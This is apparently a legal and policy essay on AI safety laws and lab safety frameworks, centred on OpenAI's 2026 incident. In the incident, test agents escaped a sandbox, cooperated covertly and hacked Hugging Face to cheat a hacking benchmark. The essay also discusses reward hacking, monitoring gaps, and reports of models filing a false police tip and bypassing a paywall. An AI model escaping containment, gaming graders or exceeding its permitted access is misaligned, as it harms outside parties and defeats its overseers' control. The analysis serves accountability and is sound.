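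The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the substance of what developers do. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Under Article 55, the developer must:

- evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing
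- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level
- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay
- ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

The second duty has no counterpart in SB 53. SB 53 requires a developer to follow whatever it wrote about mitigation, but Article 55 requires a developer in the EU market to mitigate the risk even if it wrote nothing. But Article 55 does not specify how far the developer must go, so it works as a standard, and somebody else has to decide what it requires.

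Much of that content comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act, but one that does not follow the code must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

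Similarly, British employers who depart from an approved code of practice have to justify their alternative. This requirement makes a vague duty such as "mitigate" easier to enforce.

### State of the art, appropriate and acceptable

The code's safety chapter defines several terms that safety frameworks leave undefined. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of these models generally accept as the best for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The "state of the art" is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A measure is "appropriate" if it is "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", whether the developer uses best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

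On its own, that definition of "appropriate" would let a developer choose the least demanding method. But in the code's opening principles, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

Suppose most developers test a model's hacking ability with written questions, while a few give it tools and let it attack a simulated company network. The simulated attack would be the state of the art. A developer whose model could not answer even the easiest questions might reasonably skip the simulation, because the simpler test has already ruled out the danger. But if the model answered most of the questions correctly, the developer would need to run the simulation.

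The code's "best practice" corresponds roughly to accepted practice, the lowest of the three levels in the Kalkar case. Its "state of the art" falls somewhere between the upper two, because it includes the forefront of research as well as technology that companies already use. An entire industry that did too little could not defend itself by citing its own customs. But experts may disagree about where the forefront lies, and many of the best-informed work for the companies under review.

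The code leaves each signatory to decide what level of risk is "acceptable". The signatory must define measurable tiers of risk, based at least on what the model can do, or explain why other criteria are more suitable. It must then justify treating risks that meet its criteria as acceptable, and allow a safety margin. It may develop, release or use the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable.

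The last step is firm, like the Seoul commitment not to deploy a model above the company's own thresholds. The company still chooses the criteria, but it must send its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can then ask why the company set a tier where it did. SB 53 does not give anyone the job of approving or rejecting a threshold.

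Developers have had to comply with Article 55 since 2 August 2025, but they have until August 2027 for models already on the market by then. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

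The Act does not let injured people sue for damages under Article 55. But a breach may help them prove a defect under the new product liability directive, if courts accept that Article 55 is one of the mandatory safety requirements the directive covers.

The main differences between these laws are as follows.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act | EU AI Act |
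|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | None | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Do the precautions have to be good enough? | Yes, under a duty of reasonable care | No | No | No | Yes, under a duty to mitigate systemic risks |
| Who sees the framework? | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The AI Office, if the developer signed the code |
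| Who checks compliance? | An auditor and the attorney general | The attorney general | An oversight office and the attorney general | An auditor and the state | The AI Office |

### The federal position

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and the White House has preferred voluntary promises. In late September 2026, executives from the top AI companies met President Trump and endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The White House Accord of that month has no penalty for companies that break it, so it adds no enforceable duty of care. A court could still treat a widely shared promise as some evidence of what the industry considers reasonable.

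Members of Congress have proposed three stricter approaches, none of which had become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the argument over whether their precautions were good enough would happen before anyone could be hurt.

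Transformer describes only one of the three, the SAFE AI Act, as making developers liable to third parties for unintended model behaviour. The Act is still a discussion draft. If the final text imposed this liability without requiring proof of carelessness, the liability would be strict, and reasonable care would be no defence.

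## Can a lab be held to its own published framework?

Governments can sometimes hold a lab to its published framework, but the people the framework is meant to protect usually cannot. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Consumer-protection and securities laws penalise misleading statements, whether or not the company made a binding promise. Several cases against AI developers were under way in early December 2026, but no court appears to have ruled that a developer broke its framework.

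### Contract

A promise to the public can be a contract. In Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball (1893), the classic English example, a company advertised a £100 reward to anyone who caught influenza after using its device as directed. Mrs Carlill did, and the Court of Appeal made the company pay. The company argued that the advertisement was mere sales talk, but the advertisement also said the company had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show it was sincere.

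Safety frameworks don't involve this kind of exchange. The smoke ball company asked readers to use its product in return for the promise, but a developer that publishes a framework asks readers for nothing. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without an exchange if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result, but few members of the public could show that they acted differently because of a framework.

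Customers have a stronger claim if their contract includes the framework. A hospital buying access to a model could ask the developer to promise to follow its framework. If the developer agreed, the hospital could sue over a breach. Standard terms rarely include such a promise. Even with one, the hospital could normally recover only its own losses, and it might have none if the developer skipped a test and nothing went wrong.

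Governments have more bargaining power. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Among other things, the agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees warning signs that OpenAI's nonprofit parent is not supervising the company as independently as the restructuring agreements intended. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, so they give governments no comparable power.

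### Which framework SB 53 covers

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. The attorney general does not have to be a party to any contract to do this. But Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

It may be unclear which document a developer has to follow. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and calls its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, has the same legal role, while the Preparedness Framework describes OpenAI's own approach, including where that goes beyond legal requirements. The companies therefore make some of their most important commitments, such as OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards,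 in documents they do not treat as their legal frameworks.

A court might not accept this division. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that definition. Senator Wiener also described the bill as making companies' voluntary safety commitments legally enforceable, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. Anthropic could reply that the law requires only one framework and lets the developer choose which one.

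### The Midas Project's allegations

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. The dispute is about risk assessments that OpenAI allegedly promised in its Frontier Governance Framework but did not publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

That framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and describes three tiers of severity for each except manipulation. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but did not publish a tier for any of these releases. The Midas Project was particularly concerned about loss of control, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in July. OpenAI had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework,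 but the Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no loss-of-control assessment.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53, and that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

The wording of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework supports arguments on both sides. OpenAI says it uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", and does not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. However, it also says, without the "where appropriate and practicable" qualification, that it reviews the tiers for every category before accepting the remaining risk, and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. SB 53 separately requires a developer to publish a summary of the assessments it carries out under its framework.

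The complaint about missing tier numbers therefore looks weaker than the complaint about loss of control. If OpenAI assessed that risk, it should have published something about the result; otherwise, it would have to explain why an assessment was impracticable for its most capable model. The Midas Project can't take this claim to court under SB 53, so it remains an allegation.

The group had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. It argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Preparedness Framework was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*,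 Gallagher's essay for the Midas Project, adds that OpenAI admitted it had no robust way to test for that ability.

It is hard to predict how a court would resolve an ambiguity like this. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt the developer. But they also tend to give a narrow reading to laws that impose penalties, which would help the developer.

Numerical limits reduce this problem but do not remove it. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% for dishonesty on the MASK test, according to Gallagher. The company had published its 50% limit a week earlier. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

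### Facts, promises and vague praise

A company can also be liable for misleading people about its safety practices. Courts usually reject such claims if the statement was only an aspiration or vague praise, which lawyers call puffery. They reason that sensible people do not rely on a statement that nobody could prove true or false.

In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for Hewlett-Packard in a lawsuit over its code of ethics. The company's chief executive had resigned after an investigation into inaccurate expense reports and a relationship with a contractor. Shareholders sued because the company had promoted the code while he was breaking it. The court held that the code was "inherently aspirational". It set out how employees should behave and did not guarantee that they all would.

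Massey Energy was less successful at getting a shareholder lawsuit dismissed. The company had told investors that its rate of lost-time accidents was better than the industry average. After an explosion at one of its West Virginia coal mines killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders alleged that the figures were false. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million. A reported accident rate is a factual claim, so a company can't easily defend it as an aspiration.

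OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains statements of several kinds. The right-hand column is a prediction, since no court has considered them.

| Statement in the framework | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| "we are committed to safely developing and deploying highly capable AI models" | An aspiration, too general to prove false |
| OpenAI uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | A qualified description, misleading if OpenAI had no real practice of using them |
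| "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" | A factual claim about isolating models and limiting their outgoing connections, which technical records could confirm or disprove |
| OpenAI will publish material changes within 30 days | A promise with a deadline that anyone can check |

The statement about sandboxing could be awkward for OpenAI because its agents reached the internet two months after the framework came out. But the statement appears in a list of protections against insider threats, so OpenAI could argue that it does not describe conditions in research tests. The words "by default" also allow for exceptions.

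A broken promise is not necessarily deceptive, because the company may have meant to keep it and changed its mind later, but an opinion can mislead even if the company sincerely holds it. In Omnicare (2015), the US Supreme Court gave the example of a company that tells investors it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Similarly, a developer that said it believed its safeguards were sufficient could mislead people if it had never tested them.

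### The states' lawsuits

State attorneys general can sue companies that deceive consumers. California's attorney general relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices, according to the *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*. The state does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that a particular customer lost money.

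Few ChatGPT users have read a safety framework, so OpenAI could argue that its framework is not aimed at consumers. Kasky v. Nike (2002) makes that argument harder to win in California. Nike had used press releases and letters to newspapers and universities to defend conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's Supreme Court held that these statements could count as commercial speech, and so be subject to consumer law, even though they were part of a public debate. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false.

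On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states mainly allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

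The word "adequate" may hurt the states' case because it is close to the vague language that courts excuse. They will have a stronger case if they can show that a specific statement about testing was untrue.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported that OpenAI replied that its protections for young users were "industry-leading" and that no system could be perfect. OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the Associated Press noted that the allegations might all predate that version. This timing could weaken the case for a court order, but it would not make OpenAI's earlier statements accurate.

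California's own suit relates more closely to safety frameworks. Bonta filed it on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). It concerns the July attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face over about two and a half days. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but that it missed signs of the agents' escape for weeks and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

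Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". In a deception case, the state can use a departure from those policies as evidence that OpenAI's public description of its practices was false, without having to show that the policies were binding.

OpenAI responded that Bonta seemed to be singling it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. This response might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were no worse than its competitors', but it is a weaker answer to the deception claim, because other companies' problems would not make OpenAI's description of its own controls true.

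This law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court may count each misleading communication as a separate violation, so the total can far exceed the maximum under SB 53. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

### The Public Citizen lawsuit

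Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, brought a much broader case in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks a court order to block further development of the most advanced models and does not seek compensation.

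They argue that the companies know their systems could cause a catastrophe, do not understand how those systems work and have "no realistic plan" to prevent the harm. If that is right, a company could be acting unfairly even if it follows its framework perfectly. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own statements. For example, Anthropic's chief executive estimated a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

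The nonprofits face obstacles that Bonta does not. As private plaintiffs, they must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, so the nonprofits may meet it. They would then have to persuade a judge to halt an industry, and California courts can decline unfair competition claims that would require them to set complex economic policy. The allegations remain unproven.

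### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's planned stock market listing exposes it to stricter rules on what it says about safety. In most securities fraud cases, investors must prove that a company misled them knowingly or recklessly. But people who buy shares in an initial offering can recover from the company for a material false statement in the registration document, even if it was an honest mistake. The usual statutory protection for forecasts also does not apply to initial offerings.

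Anthropic filed its registration document on 26 October. In it, the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic added in an amended version on 10 November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Public Citizen complaint.

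Anthropic's S-1 filing seems to promise little restraint. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic plays down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By this account, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. That matches the current Responsible Scaling Policy, so an investor could hardly claim that Anthropic had promised to pause alone.

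Warning investors about a risk normally protects a company, because they can't easily say later that they weren't told. But a warning can expose the company to a claim if it describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data after it had learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The Ninth Circuit allowed a claim over this to proceed in 2023. An AI developer might face a similar claim if it warned that its agents "could" escape its control after several had already done so.

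Securities law protects investors, not the public. Shareholders can get damages only if the misleading statement caused them to lose money. If a developer quietly skipped a safety test and its share price never fell, shareholders would have nothing to recover.

### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

The main objection to enforcing frameworks is that companies will respond by promising less, since they could be penalized for breaking a commitment but not for leaving it out. New York courts keep strict internal rules away from juries for a similar reason.

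Anthropic's conduct gives the objection some support. It published its compliance framework just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher calls that document significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it sets no binding mitigations for its risk tiers. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped the Responsible Scaling Policy's general promise to pause.

However, Anthropic's staff have given other reasons for dropping that promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that the company couldn't commit alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI removed its fixed limit on releasing risky models in April 2025, before SB 53 passed. Companies evidently weaken their frameworks without the threat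 of enforcement, so leaving frameworks unenforceable would not preserve strong promises.

SB 53's small penalties don't fully answer the objection. A $1 million fine means little to OpenAI, which Gallagher reports was valued at $730 billion. But replacing a deadline with the word "regularly" costs even less, and a finding that a company broke the law could help other people suing it.

It might not matter if companies removed promises they never intended to keep, since a short list of reliable commitments is more useful than a long list nobody can rely on. It would be a greater loss if they removed ambitious commitments they would have tried hard to meet. Companies can partly avoid this by publishing such commitments explicitly as goals, as Anthropic does in its safety roadmap. A court would probably treat a missed goal as a failed aspiration, provided the company had not misrepresented its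 progress.

Deception law covers false statements in voluntary policies as well as in compliance frameworks, so a company can't safely make misleading claims just by keeping them out of its compliance framework. But this also gives the company a reason to make its voluntary policy vaguer. The Public Citizen suit gives companies a reason to say less about danger, because the plaintiffs use the companies' warnings against them. SB 53's reporting duties somewhat limit what companies can withhold.

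A minimum standard would deal with the problem more directly, because a company could not escape it by promising less. Gallagher compares frameworks with financial accounts. In the US, auditors check companies' accounts against rules written by an independent expert board, supervised by a federal regulator, rather than by the companies themselves. Gallagher quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who sees SB 53's lack of detailed requirements as arguably a strength, because AI changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical details, but thinks an independent body could.

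Developers have been willing to accept some enforcement if it applies to their competitors too. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it supported making developers "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks". A shared minimum would reduce the disadvantage of being the only careful company. But any commitment above that minimum would still be voluntary, and companies would have a reason to word it cautiously.

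## Would a lab that followed its framework have taken reasonable care?

A lab could follow its framework without taking reasonable care, because a framework can omit a precaution that a reasonable developer would take, and courts don't let a company set its own standard of care. A lab that broke a strict framework might still have met the legal standard.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The incident is a good test of this question. OpenAI has since published a detailed account of what its staff knew and when, but no court has decided whether the company was careless.

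### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a software flaw to find a hidden answer. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, because it wanted to know what the models could do without them. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

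Some agents got stuck, reached the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions, and attacked it. About 700 agents were involved, according to California's legal complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Much of this effort was unnecessary even for cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grading system would also check how they had found it.

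The sequence of warnings matters most for the legal question.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission during training | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Took control of a shared internal service | Staff traced a security alert to the hacking test, but on-call responders advised that the run did not have to stop |
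| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service and caused an outage | Staff found the takeover, shut the service down, made fixes and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 16–17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own systems | After Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
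| 19–21 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert led staff to stop the tests, link them to Hugging Face and announce the incident |

The two sides disagree about how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its own alert came first, on 19 July, and that a conversation with Hugging Face the next day confirmed the connection. Either way, the agents had been back on the internet for eleven days before anyone stopped them. The Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI noticed well after the threat had been contained and the FBI had been alerted.

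OpenAI then shut down the research model, moved risky work into more isolated sandboxes and cut back internet access. It now monitors the reasoning of its most capable models in every training run and evaluation that gives them tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

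### What OpenAI's frameworks covered

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework hardly applied to this kind of test, because it requires safeguards during development only for Critical models. OpenAI had no plans to deploy the research model, and it did not announce until September that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI could therefore run the research model without its usual safeguards and still argue that it had followed the framework.

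A lab learns whether a model is Critical partly by testing how well it hacks, so a model that turns out to be Critical already needed safeguards during the test. The agents' conduct in July came close to OpenAI's description of the Critical level, since they found unknown flaws and exploited them in protected systems without a person guiding each step. A more cautious framework would treat a new model as Critical until tests showed otherwise.

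OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework came closer to covering the incident, because it addresses loss of control and sandboxing. But OpenAI had a sandbox, which it says it had tested and validated, and it restricted internet access. It can argue that it never guaranteed the sandbox would hold.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, disputes that OpenAI followed its own policies. Even if OpenAI did follow them, it would still face the ordinary legal questions about effort and care.

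### Did OpenAI take all reasonable steps?

OpenAI had not promised Hugging Face any particular effort, so no efforts clause applies. The Delaware judges' approach is still useful because they examined what a company knew at each point and which reasonable steps it did not take.

The decision on 27 June to let the run continue is hard to defend, because responders had linked an alert to agents that were using an internal service to communicate and move around the network. When they had a second chance on 5 July, they did much more. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the known weaknesses and told the software's maker about the flaw. But the tests restarted two days later, when the leaders in charge of the response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication. Another team had seen signs of that communication in May.

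As in the Alexion case, a judge could find that a diligent company would have gathered more information before acting.

OpenAI's best defence is that its response was reasonable at the time even though it failed. J&J successfully made a similar argument about its strategy for the Monarch robot. OpenAI's responders fixed the flaw they had found, and the agents then used a different one that nobody knew about. The defence is less convincing because the agents had also shown that they would try to get out, and fixing one flaw did not address that.

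OpenAI came close to conceding the point when it wrote in its blog post that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report has "could have" instead. A plaintiff would quote the blog post, because "should" suggests that staff made a mistake, while "could" suggests only that they had the opportunity to act.

An inward-facing standard also counts against OpenAI. The company already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads the reasoning a model writes as it works and flags signs of misconduct. This monitoring covered many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests in this incident. Models attempting to hack with reduced safeguards therefore had less of this monitoring than models writing ordinary code.

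OpenAI can object that a hacking test isn't comparable to everyday coding, because safeguards would distort its results. That is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks hacking, but a much weaker reason to leave out a monitor, which can watch a model without limiting what it can do.

An outward-facing standard is harder to apply because labs publish little about how they contain models during tests. OpenAI's point that other labs face the same problem has some support. The nonprofits' complaint, from Platkin LLP, cites press reports that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that Anthropic's Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data.

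These reports suggest that other labs also struggled to control their agents. They don't show what precautions those labs took, and two labs can have the same problem while one works much harder to contain it. A court would need evidence about sandboxes, monitoring and staffing at several competitors, which it could probably get only by ordering them to produce documents.

### Which cheap precautions were missing?

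OpenAI's reports point to four precautions that a plaintiff could put to a jury.

| Precaution | Why a jury might require it | OpenAI's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run on 27 June | Responders already knew that agents were misusing an internal service | Nobody had yet attacked an outside company in this test |
| Delay the restart in July | Agents had just taken over a service, and nobody had fully explained how they were cooperating | Staff had fixed the known flaws, and delay holds up safety research |
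| Extend reasoning monitors to the tests | OpenAI already owned the technology | It had put monitoring first where it expected more risk |
| Give the agents the standard instructions used in ChatGPT | In a later experiment, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold | Nobody knew this in July, and such instructions might hide a model's true abilities |

The last precaution seems to take very little effort, but there is also a strong objection to it. A lab that tests only well-behaved versions of a model may underestimate what someone could do with a stolen copy. OpenAI could perhaps have tested both versions, starting with the safer one and moving to the other once it trusted the sandbox.

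The answer depends heavily on which precaution is considered, as some invented figures show. Suppose that delaying the restart would have cost $5 million in lost research time and cut the chance of a serious break-in at another company by ten percentage points. Under Learned Hand's formula, OpenAI had to wait only if the damage would exceed $50 million. Suppose also that extending the monitors would have cost $200,000 and cut the chance by five percentage points. OpenAI then had to extend them if the damage would exceed $4 million.

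Reasonable care is judged by foreseeable harm, so Hugging Face's actual costs do not settle which side of those lines OpenAI was on. Agents that could break into Hugging Face might have broken into a hospital instead, so a jury could consider more serious harms than the one that happened.

If competitors also left their hacking tests unmonitored, OpenAI could present this as evidence that its conduct was normal. This would not be a complete defence, because under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can find a whole industry careless. The monitors are closely comparable to the working radios that the tugs lacked in that case, since OpenAI already had monitors and used them elsewhere, but the stronger sandboxes are less comparable because they required substantial engineering.

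A lab can also argue that it needs fewer precautions because its models are not yet very dangerous. In October 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. But it reached this view mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

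Under Hand's formula, limited capabilities are a legitimate reason to spend less on safeguards, because they reduce the probability of harm. But this reason weakens as models become more capable. A lab that relies on it has to notice when it no longer applies, and must test its models as if that might already have happened.

### Was a better safeguard feasible?

The answer depends on which meaning of "state of the art" applies. Testing a model in a sandbox with restricted internet access may well have matched accepted practice, the lowest of the three levels in German law. OpenAI's position is weaker at the middle level, the best feasible technique, because stronger controls appear to have been feasible. On 20 July, the day after the alert, it began requiring a stronger type of sandbox for all work in the affected research environment and initially blocked all outbound connections. It later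 removed the compromised service from that environment.

A company that can introduce a safeguard this quickly will struggle to argue that the safeguard was impossible two weeks earlier. If OpenAI argued this, a court could let the plaintiff use the improvements to rebut it.

A feasible precaution can still be burdensome. Some research needs limited access to software packages or web pages, and OpenAI described its old controls as a balance between security and usefulness, given the threats it then understood. It has reported significant costs and delays from the new controls. Blocking all connections was an emergency measure, and a jury might accept that no lab could work that way permanently. The stronger sandboxes and wider monitoring are more likely to count as reasonable alternatives, because OpenAI has decided to keep them.

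Even the improved system might fall short of the highest standard, which is set by the latest scientific knowledge. In August, OpenAI was still building monitoring that could shut down a dangerous run without waiting for a person. If a law demanded that standard, as Germany's Atomic Energy Act did for reactors, OpenAI might have to stop such tests until the technology was ready.

In an American case, the state of the art would probably be relevant only as evidence of what a careful developer could have done. Product liability may not apply, because OpenAI was using the research model internally and had not sold it.

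### Could OpenAI have foreseen the attack?

California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI was also testing models for their ability to hack, had removed some of their safeguards, and had seen agents leave the sandbox.

The test's design was another warning sign. ExploitGym had cautioned that some of its 898 tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI calculated the 93% figure afterwards, but AI researchers had known for years that models sometimes cheat to earn a reward, and a persistent model has little else to try when a task is impossible.

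OpenAI describes the incident as a rare and unexpected combination of events. It believes this was the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The agents were working on separate tasks and were not supposed to communicate, yet they divided up the work and shared what they found. They also used unreported flaws in other companies' software. A reasonable company in May might not have predicted any of that.

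Courts usually ask whether a company could foresee the general kind of harm, not exactly how it happened. By that standard, OpenAI's argument is fairly strong for the first escape but weak for the attack on Hugging Face. By 5 July its staff knew that agents in the same test had taken over an internal service, so an attack on an outside system was an obvious next possibility, even if nobody could have predicted the victim or the flaw.

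*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, considers cases with fewer warnings, in which an autonomous agent injures someone and the developer argues that nobody could have predicted how. It proposes that judges use clear categories that favour injured people, rather than the detailed facts, to decide whether the developer owed a duty. Juries would still consider foreseeability when deciding breach and causation, so developers would not be liable for everything.

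The proposal would stop some cases from failing before a jury hears any evidence, but it covers only personal injury, so it would not help Hugging Face. Its justification is also debatable. The article treats unpredictability as the result of developers' choices, because they often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of making models understandable. This reasoning is fair if a developer rejected a more predictable design that would have done the same job. For the most capable models, it is doubtful that such a design exists, and the choice may be whether to build the model at all.

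### Would more care have prevented it?

Causation is easiest to prove for the restart of the tests. If OpenAI had kept them switched off after 5 July, the agents could not have attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI might say that the agents would have escaped in some later test, but a court would ask whether the restart caused the injury that occurred.

The case for better monitoring is less certain. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve that system, so the monitors available in early July might not have done as well. In October, METR also reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. And an alert helps only if someone acts on it, which the responders on 27 June did not do.

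OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for tampering with its environment. The agents that resumed the unauthorised communication in July came from a model that had trained while the earlier channel was open. If staff had closed that channel and corrected the training in May, the model might not have learned this behaviour. That is plausible, but an expert for OpenAI could reasonably reply that nobody can rerun the training to find out.

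OpenAI could also blame the Hugging Face users who had left their credentials exposed on the internet, and Hugging Face itself, whose systems contained flaws. These facts probably would not excuse OpenAI, because exposed credentials and software flaws are common and a hacking agent will look for them. But California courts can divide responsibility between careless parties, as Hand did with the owner of the barge, so a court might reduce an award against OpenAI.

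### Who could recover money?

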